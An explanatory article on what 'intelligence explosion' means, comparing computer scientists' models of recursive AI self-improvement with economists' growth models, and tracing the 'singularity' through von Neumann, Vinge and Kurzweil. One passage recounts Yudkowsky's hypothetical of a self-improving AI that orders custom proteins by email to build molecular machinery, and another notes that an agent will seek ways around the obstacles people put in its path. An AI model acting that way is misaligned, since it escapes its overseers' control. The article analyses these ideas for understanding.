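# Intelligence explosion: what the term means, and how economists and computer scientists use it differently

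## The original idea and the growth concepts needed to discuss it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that AI capability grows faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades mostly computer scientists, philosophers and science fiction writers discussed it. Economists have since built models in which AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and have borrowed some of the vocabulary, including "explosion" and "singularity". Economists and computer scientists do not always mean the same thing by these words. Explaining the differences requires Good's argument, one equation about growth, and two concepts from economics: output, and how easily one input to production can replace another.

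### Good's argument

Good (1965), who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* mainly to explain how brains work, because he expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. The argument about an explosion takes up one paragraph. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints that paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then asks what would have to be true for the argument to work.

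Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations leave out the proviso at the end of his sentence, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

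The first step of the loop looks fairly secure. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself, if a better one is possible. There is still a small gap, because Good compared the machine with any one person, however clever, while a real one would come from a whole research field, with its laboratories and accumulated know-how. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of all of them together.

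An intelligence explosion requires AI to build better AI repeatedly. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit, with the first AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on. When AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term even when people still do almost all the work or when the gains soon taper off. This usage is sensible because the process can happen without accelerating.

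Good gave no argument that the improvement would accelerate. Each generation is a better designer, which makes the next improvement easier, but the easiest improvements have already been made, which makes it harder. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires the first effect to keep up with the second, so that each step is at least as easy as the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later called an assumption of this kind the proportionality thesis. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

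Good's conclusion needs a premise he did not state, which is that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the eighth successor passes 2 and the seventy-third passes 1,000. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, gives an example in which each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first gain is one half, the successors score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, improving forever without reaching 2. Every machine in both sequences designs a better one, as Good supposed, but only the first sequence is an explosion. Walsh uses halving as an illustration and offers no measurement to support that rate. Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned whether an explosion would follow, which Good had called unquestionable.

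Good had thought about limits elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traces his description of the mechanism to 1959. In a passage that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes, Good imagined spending $100 million on a machine good enough to start work on an even better one. Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had no more mental potential than a small lizard. He thought a machine to match a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

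In his 1962 essay, Good forecast an explosive development in science, rather than the intelligence explosion of the famous paragraph. He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which does not require the speed to keep rising. In another note, he considered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insurmountable problems of organization, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, but he thought other explanations more acceptable. He also acknowledged the main objection to his argument, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but regarded it as "odds on" that there was none.

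### One equation, three kinds of growth

Good wrote down no model of his explosion, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) observes. The usual way to supply one is to let A stand for the capability of AI systems, on some scale, and to let the speed at which A rises depend on A itself:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p, which Ord writes as r, sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, its rate of change is multiplied by 2^p. Good assumed, without arguing for it, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. If an improvement means doubling A, then no doubling can take longer than the one before, which is true when p is 1 or more.

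The table shows the difference in three cases by giving the time at which A reaches a given level. In each case, A and k both equal 1 at the start.

| Growth exponent p | A reaches 2 | A reaches 4 | A reaches 8 | A reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 | 3.66 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

With p at 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. This is sub-exponential growth, meaning that A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. A still passes every level eventually. Ord notes that this is a by-product of the equation's form. Diminishing returns in a power law slow growth without ever stopping it, whereas other equations, like Walsh's sequence, level off. A low p therefore cannot represent a hard ceiling on machine intelligence.

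When p is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time, 0.69. This is exponential growth, in which A rises by the same percentage in every period. Exponential growth can be slow or fast. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs twenty. He also distinguishes two senses of "accelerating". Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the year before, but not in relative terms, since the percentage stays the same. People who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating may be using different senses of the word.

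When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The intervals are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1, so A doubles endlessly before time 1, when the equation makes it infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The growth is also super-exponential, which means that its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. In this equation any p above 1 produces both, though some other equations give super-exponential growth with no singularity.

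If A starts at 1 and k is 1, the singularity comes at time 1/(p − 1) when p is above 1. That is time 10 if p is 1.1 and time 100 if p is 1.01. If p is 0.99, the singularity never comes. A small difference in p can therefore determine whether A becomes infinite in finite time, but the curves are hard to tell apart at first. The first doubling takes 0.67 units of time when p is 1.1 and 0.69 when p is 1. Growing a thousandfold takes 5 units when p is 1.1 and 6.9 when p is 1.

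Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks A will become infinite, and takes the singularity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. The best-known warning against extrapolating such growth comes from population. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model, which Thorstad recounts, fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad concludes that advocates of an intelligence explosion must show that fast growth would last through many orders of magnitude, not just that growth has been fast so far. This seems right, but it is a general point about extrapolation and doesn't show where the growth of AI in particular would flatten.

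Ord's defense of such models is compatible with it. Exponential growth also breaks down eventually, usually by bending into an S-curve, but biologists still use it to model the early growth of a population. A super-exponential curve might hold for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability, since so much of the climb happens near the end. When p = 2, A takes half the time to the singularity to go from 1 to 2, and the next 49.9% to go from 2 to 1,000. An intelligence explosion depends on how high A climbs before the equation fails.

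The exponent p determines the shape of the growth curve, and k determines its speed. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens his discussion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission led on average to very slightly more than one further fission, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delay, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, which would have been a disaster. Growth is exponential in both cases, with p equal to 1, but it is about 1,200 times faster without the delay.

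AI can therefore cause danger and upheaval even if p never exceeds 1. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The world would then get a decade of progress every year, though the curve would keep the same shape.

### Output, productivity and capability

Economists mostly apply equations of this kind to two other quantities, output and productivity. They measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year, and correct for inflation when they compare years. World output is the total for all countries. Productivity is output per unit of input. Labor productivity is output divided by hours of work. Total factor productivity is a broader measure, and its growth is the part of a rise in output that more labor and more capital (machines, buildings, software)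 do not account for. Economists commonly treat it as a rough measure of technology.

A standard growth model ties these together. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the field, uses a version in which output depends on capital and labor, and technology multiplies the effective amount of each. If a better tool lets one worker do what two did before, this counts as a doubling of labor. Economists often use the letter A for technology or for the stock of ideas, so an equation that looks exactly like the one above can be about something else. If their A becomes infinite, the model describes limitless technology or productivity, and it need not include a machine smarter than a person.

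Capability is what a system can do. Researchers usually measure it with tests, such as the share of a set of programming problems a system solves or the length of the tasks it can finish. Scores rise as soon as a new system does better on the tests, but GDP rises only when somebody uses the system to make things that other people buy, which may take years of reorganizing firms and winning over customers. GDP also weights things by their prices, so a service that AI makes almost free can come to count for little in GDP, however good the service is.

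Computing is the standard example of how much faster computing power can grow than economic output. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), observes that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that half-century, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year, which multiplies output by only about 2.7.

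The comparison shows that one input can grow enormously while output grows at an ordinary rate. It is weaker as a forecast for AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those slower human decisions limited the gains from faster computing. If AI also made those decisions, that limit would disappear, and the outcome would depend on which slow tasks remained.

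### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this kind of brake with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, buyers who want the most output for their money will use σ% more of it relative to the other. Trammell and Korinek illustrate one extreme with left and right shoes. Nobody buys extra left shoes just because they have become cheaper, so σ is 0, and the number of usable pairs equals the number of whichever shoe is scarcer. When σ is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable and buyers use whichever is cheaper.

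Most of the interest lies between the extremes. Take two inputs with equal weight, which might be the work that computers do and the work that people do. The standard formula is

output = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and X and Z are the amounts of the two inputs. When σ is exactly 1 the formula turns into the square root of X times Z, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1 as well. Then X rises enormously while Z stays where it was.

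| Elasticity of substitution σ | Output when X = 10,000 | Output when X = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 2,550 | about 250,500 |

In the top row, ten thousand times as much computer work doubles output, and a further hundredfold rise adds almost nothing. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. The ceiling depends on the weights, and would be 10 if the fast input had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but output still grows much less than the fast input. At σ = 2 output is roughly proportional to the fast input, at about a quarter of its level. Depending on σ, the same increase in computer work can therefore double output or make it thousands of times larger.

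Economists who model the effects of AI therefore choose σ with care. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, set σ below 1 across the tasks that make up production, so that slow tasks act as weak links. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists with a more dramatic model, sets σ at 1. The columnists acknowledge that this choice rules out bottlenecks by assumption and that real bottlenecks matter, but they argue that automating new tasks fast enough could make up for them.

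Trammell and Korinek cite estimates from various places and periods that favor the lower figure, putting the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital well below 1. These estimates are a reasonable starting point, but they don't cover AI. They come from economies in which capital meant things like looms, trucks and spreadsheets, which needed people to work with them. A machine that can do a worker's whole job is a closer substitute for the worker than a loom was, and Trammell and Korinek caution that the elasticity may change over time.

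Good's loop and the rapid growth described by the economists' equations can therefore each occur without the other. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as" a general economic speedup. In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to make more machines would raise economic growth dramatically even if they did no research, while automating all research might not be enough by itself. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't treat AI research separately, but pools ideas about AI with all other ideas.

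People who talk about an explosion may mean that AI systems get better at intellectual work at an ever faster rate, or that the economy's output of goods and services grows at an ever faster rate.

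## The computer scientists' account: a runaway in machine capability

Good asserted that machines designing machines would cause an explosion, but he did not explain why each round would be faster than the last. Later writers explained the speedup by pointing out that if the researchers are programs, better computers let them do more research, including research into better computers.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

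Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, turned this idea into a model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He attributed this to the work of computer scientists, and supposed that machines with human-level ability would eventually join them. When the machines match the human community, twice as much research gets done, so the cost halves every two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more machine researchers, which bring the cost down even faster.

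Two equations describe the loop:

rate of change of c = R × x

rate of change of ln x = a × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, on a scale where 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. The constant a is 0.173, which makes the cost halve every four years for as long as c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

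rate of change of c = a × (c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so the growth exponent p is effectively 2 and the model has a finite-time singularity for any positive amount of spending. c becomes infinite after about 4.5 years when R is 1, 11 years when R is 0.1, and 21.5 years when R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive.

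Solomonoff thought the 11-year case realistic. He guessed that a computer as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to $100 million after 40 years, and spending $10 million a year would then put R at 0.1. He did not expect c to become infinite, which he called "a bit high", but he thought it very likely to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He thought new technologies might continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that his only evidence was the past trend.

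Ord gives a simpler version of the argument, with rounder numbers. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers work on it. Once the researchers are programs, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, speed passes every finite level within four years.

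This version assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Ord objects that Moore's law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computing power, has taken more and more labor and capital to sustain. The argument still holds if the required work grows slowly enough. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years instead of 4. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the added work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential.

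In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the least improvement in computer speed that would still produce a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. This is reasonable when innovations are independent, since an algorithm that halves the computation and a circuit that doubles the computing power together give a fourfold gain. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Evidently to his surprise, he still found a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. Computing power could grow this way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to what people and machines knew.

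Suppose every piece of knowledge takes the same amount of computer work and the first takes two years. If computing power after n pieces is n² times what it was after the first, the total time is 2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as great, the total is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The dividing line between these outcomes is only slightly above n times the logarithm of n. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) restated the condition for a singularity as a growth exponent above 1. He also found an equation just below the line, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so capability grows faster than exponentially but never reaches a singularity.

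The condition is surprisingly easy to meet, but it assumes that faster computers can always do research faster. Neither Solomonoff nor Moravec included the time it takes to build a chip factory or run a physical experiment.

### Faster machines and smarter machines

The machine researchers become more numerous in Solomonoff's model and faster in Ord's version. Neither requires them to become cleverer than the people they replace. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) therefore distinguished a "speed explosion", a runaway in processing speed, from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He held that either could happen without the other.

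The difference matters for timing. Suppose the machines in the earlier example, which each design a successor 10% better than themselves, take two years per design. The seventy-third successor, the first to be more than 1,000 times as intelligent as the original machine, then arrives after 146 years. If each successor also runs twice as fast as its designer, all seventy-three arrive within four years, and so does every later successor.

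Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

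1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers wars and other disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers measured intelligence entirely by what a system does, so his argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious. He had to assume that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two systems can be compared, and he acknowledged that people might reject this.

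Chalmers supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The third premise requires an explosion and relies on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the machines one can design. Suppose an AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. If the thesis holds, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than the best that people could design, and repeating the step eventually produces a machine as far above humans as humans are above mice. If the gains shrink fast enough, the sequence levels off above the best human but short of AI++. Chalmers considered this possibility perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on it.

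By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Every premise could therefore be true without any stage happening quickly. In a reply to his commentators, he included speed in his definition, calling an intelligence explosion "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" in which each generation creates the next.

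Much recent modeling is closer to Solomonoff's account than to Chalmers's. Ord points out that when the A in a growth equation stands for the computing efficiency of machine researchers, the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labor. He calls this an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

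In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and they count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on the output of AI systems in a test of AI research skills. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It does not account for whether 20 million researchers could find enough useful experiments to do, or enough computing power to run them.

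Such models also treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues doubt that this always works, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Solomonoff similarly concluded, after finishing his essay, that a machine with n times the capacity of one person would be much more than n times as productive. He reasoned that scientists can convey little of what they know through speech and writing, whereas the parts of a single large machine could share everything. If he is right, counting researchers understates what the machines could do.

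### Reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky described the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Some of the intellectual work an AI system produces can go into giving AI systems more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The issue is how much additional intellectual work this investment yields, and whether reinvesting the gain yields as much again. Yudkowsky compared the return to the multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and used the comparison to distinguish three positions in the debate.

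If the factor is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so the return on an amount of work w is only the logarithm of w. For 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 raises the return to 6.915, and it stays at about that level. Machines as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist in this scenario, but they would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made, and they might cost more to employ than people.

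If the factor is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". People have long reinvested the gains from science and technology, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, replacing human brains with silicon ones changes the speed of growth but not its general character. Each AI system contributes only a small part of the progress, and the economy as a whole gradually speeds up.

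The "intelligence explosion" proper needs a factor well above 1 and a short delay between investment and return. Its supporters argue that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers produced compounding gains for centuries, but the human brain hardly changed. Supporters say an AI system could improve its own software or buy more hardware, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history. Yudkowsky also appealed to evolution, which did not take longer and longer to produce each more capable early human species. A footnote calls his version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution and engineering also search for better designs in different ways, so a problem that one solves easily may stop the other.

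Yudkowsky sketched how such an explosion might spread into the physical world. In his scenario, an AI system improves itself until it can predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular machinery, and then makes much faster processors. AI systems learned to predict the structures of most proteins several years ago without first improving themselves, which shows that abilities that seemed to require an explosion can arrive before one.

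He preferred economics to physics as a model for the subject. A pile of uranium doesn't try to get around the neutron-absorbing rod an engineer inserts, but an intelligent agent with a goal will look for a way around an obstacle. Economists routinely assume that firms facing an expensive input will try to substitute a cheaper one, and an AI system short of computing power might likewise look for more efficient algorithms. This is a good reason not to assume that every present bottleneck is permanent, although there may be no way around some of them.

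The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same problem as a ratio:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all the optimization power. If the system comes to supply most of it, optimization power rises with intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth exponent is 2 and there is a finite-time singularity.

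The formula usefully separates how much effort AI systems will contribute from how hard further improvement will be (recalcitrance). But researchers can't use it to predict progress unless they measure recalcitrance independently. If they infer recalcitrance from the progress that a given effort produced, the formula will fit every possible history.

### Current definitions

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that self-improving AI has moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. Definitions of an intelligence explosion have changed too. Good and Chalmers wrote about the intelligence of successive machines, while current definitions mostly refer to the pace of AI progress, which is easier to discuss without agreeing on what intelligence is.

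Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a sharp speed-up in AI progress, caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the economist Anton Korinek, so the definition has support well beyond the few people who once discussed the idea. They admit that the definition is hard to make precise, and it doesn't specify how many years or which advances count.

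Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a different test in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, written for the research organization Forethought. They count AI progress as accelerating if each step in capability, such as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 model to GPT-3, takes less time than the last. The pace must keep rising, but not by any particular amount.

The two tests can give different results, as they do for Ord's example of a single tenfold speed-up. Five years of advances would arrive in six months, which sounds like years compressed into months, but after the initial jump no step would be quicker than the last. Chan and colleagues exclude this case in a note, at least where better software is the only cause. They say their kind of explosion requires "self-sustaining acceleration", a term they take from a 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement.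 The term means that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in human labor, computing power for training or other outside inputs.

"Recursive self-improvement" varies even more in meaning. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it to a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They say that AI has not reached this point and may never do so. Under Ord's much broader definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Neither definition requires progress to accelerate.

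### Partial automation, full automation and acceleration

AI research is now partly automated. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its main codebase in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a broader measure from Anthropic, in which the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day. They caution that such figures measure activity, not how much effective research the agents contribute.

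The last few tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace, research can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, which has made human review a bottleneck.

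Automating a fixed share of research therefore gives a one-off speed-up. Progress can accelerate while the share is rising, since each additional task that AI takes over raises the limit, but this source of acceleration ends once AI does all the research. After that, the pace rises further only if the AI systems doing the research improve fast enough to outweigh its growing difficulty. Davidson and colleagues ask about this later stage and separate the "initial speed-up" from any acceleration that follows.

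The distinction matters a lot, even over a few years. Suppose a company takes 12 months to produce each new generation of AI. If automation cuts this to six months for every generation, the company produces four generations in two years instead of two. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, it produces seven in that time. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many generations would take 30 months in total.

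Anthropic describes two possible futures, substantial automation and full automation. Under substantial automation, AI does most of the work while people set the research directions and judge the results, and organizations of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Under full automation, AI systems build their successors and computing power largely determines the pace. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points toward substantial automation, but they count AI's improving judgment about what to try next as an early sign of full automation. Their evidence for that improvement is limited. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, a Claude model judged the best system's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

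### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip technology, or producing more chips. Davidson and colleagues treat these as separate feedback loops because each depends on a different kind of work. Chan and colleagues describe how quickly each kind of improvement can feed back into research.

| Loop | What AI improves | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
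| Software | Training algorithms, synthetic data, and ways of getting more from a trained model | New systems can start work almost at once, but large training runs can take three months or more |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | New designs depend on manufacturing cycles that typically take years |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots and automated factories | Factories typically take years to build |

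An explosion driven by software alone would need no new hardware and would give governments the least warning. Davidson and colleagues call this a software intelligence explosion. They call one that also needs better chip designs an AI-technology explosion, and one that needs all three loops a full-stack explosion. They think the slowest loop, chip production, is the most likely to sustain acceleration by itself. Leaving aside any human decision to slow things down, they put the probability that each loop could do so at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

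This ordering holds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the technology at all, output more than doubles. Twice as many software researchers may find less than twice as much, so a software explosion, though it would be the fastest kind, is also the least certain.

The time each turn of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits how explosive the process can be. The singularities in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations require infinitely many improvements in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink toward zero. If some step always takes at least a week, only finitely many turns fit into a year and capability stays finite. Progress can still be super-exponential, because each turn may bring a larger gain than the last. Similarly, in a model by Li and colleagues with a fixed delay between improving an AI system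 and putting it to work, the logarithm of capability grows exponentially but never reaches infinity. Training runs, experiments and factories all take time, so very fast but finite growth is a more realistic picture of an intelligence explosion than a singularity, though someone living through it might not notice the difference.

### Output, prices and wages

None of these definitions mentions economic output, prices or wages. Solomonoff's model includes the price of computing and a research budget, but only as inputs to the growth of the research community. Chan and colleagues treat faster progress in medicine or manufacturing as a possible result of an intelligence explosion. They warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Anthropic likewise says that recursive self-improvement would not by itself immediately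 change industrial production.

The chip production loop is a partial exception, because chips, robots and factories are goods, and a rapid increase in their number would raise GDP directly. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this loop is the same one others make for accelerating economic growth.

A software explosion could show up much less in economic statistics. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, and could automate a great deal before outsiders noticed. A company could complete an intelligence explosion in its own data centers before releasing any product. At that point, GDP would include the chips the company had bought, but nothing customers had made with the new systems.

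## The technological singularity and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

In most uses of the term, a technological singularity is a turning point for human life in general, so it could not go unnoticed for months, as an intelligence explosion inside one company might. Writers disagree about nearly everything else. The LessWrong online forum's entry on the term lists meanings ranging from a period of rapid change to the creation of intelligence greater than ours. The mathematician John von Neumann, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to shape the term, and each meant something different by it.

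### Von Neumann: the end of life as we know it

The best-known early use of the term "singularity" is in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

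The words are Ulam's summary, although Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, prints them as von Neumann's own. Kurzweil also cuts the phrase about changes in the way people live, which makes the remark seem more narrowly about technology than it was. In Ulam's article, the remark comes just after von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things.

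Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines here, and human inventors alone could cause the acceleration he describes. Nothing has to become infinite, either. In mathematics, a function takes almost every possible value near an essential singularity, rather than simply heading for infinity. If Ulam meant "essential singularity" technically, he was describing a history that becomes wildly erratic, but he may have used "essential" only to mean "fundamental".

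### Vinge: a limit on prediction

Vinge used "singularity" for a change caused by the creation of intelligence greater than ours. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he called it a point "where our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the rise of humans among the other animals, and thought science fiction writers were the first to feel its effects. They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now, when they extrapolated carefully, they soon reached a future they could not imagine.

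Vinge described three routes to this point besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building a mind from scratch, because engineers would not have to work out what a mind is.

Vinge's limit applies to what happens after the event, and he did forecast when the event itself would occur. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

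He also distinguished two ways of exceeding human intelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is qualitatively better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation dealt with the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind was a better way to predict the world after the singularity.

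Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, ever faster, so the future he described includes an intelligence explosion. But the limit he saw on prediction doesn't require one, because a single mind far more intelligent than ours could make our forecasts useless even if it never improved itself.

### Kurzweil: a trend with a date

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". According to LessWrong, he dates it to 2045.

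Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expects the trend to last because people use the tools of one stage to build the next, so each advance speeds up the one after it. He argues that every technology eventually reaches its limits and another then takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors.

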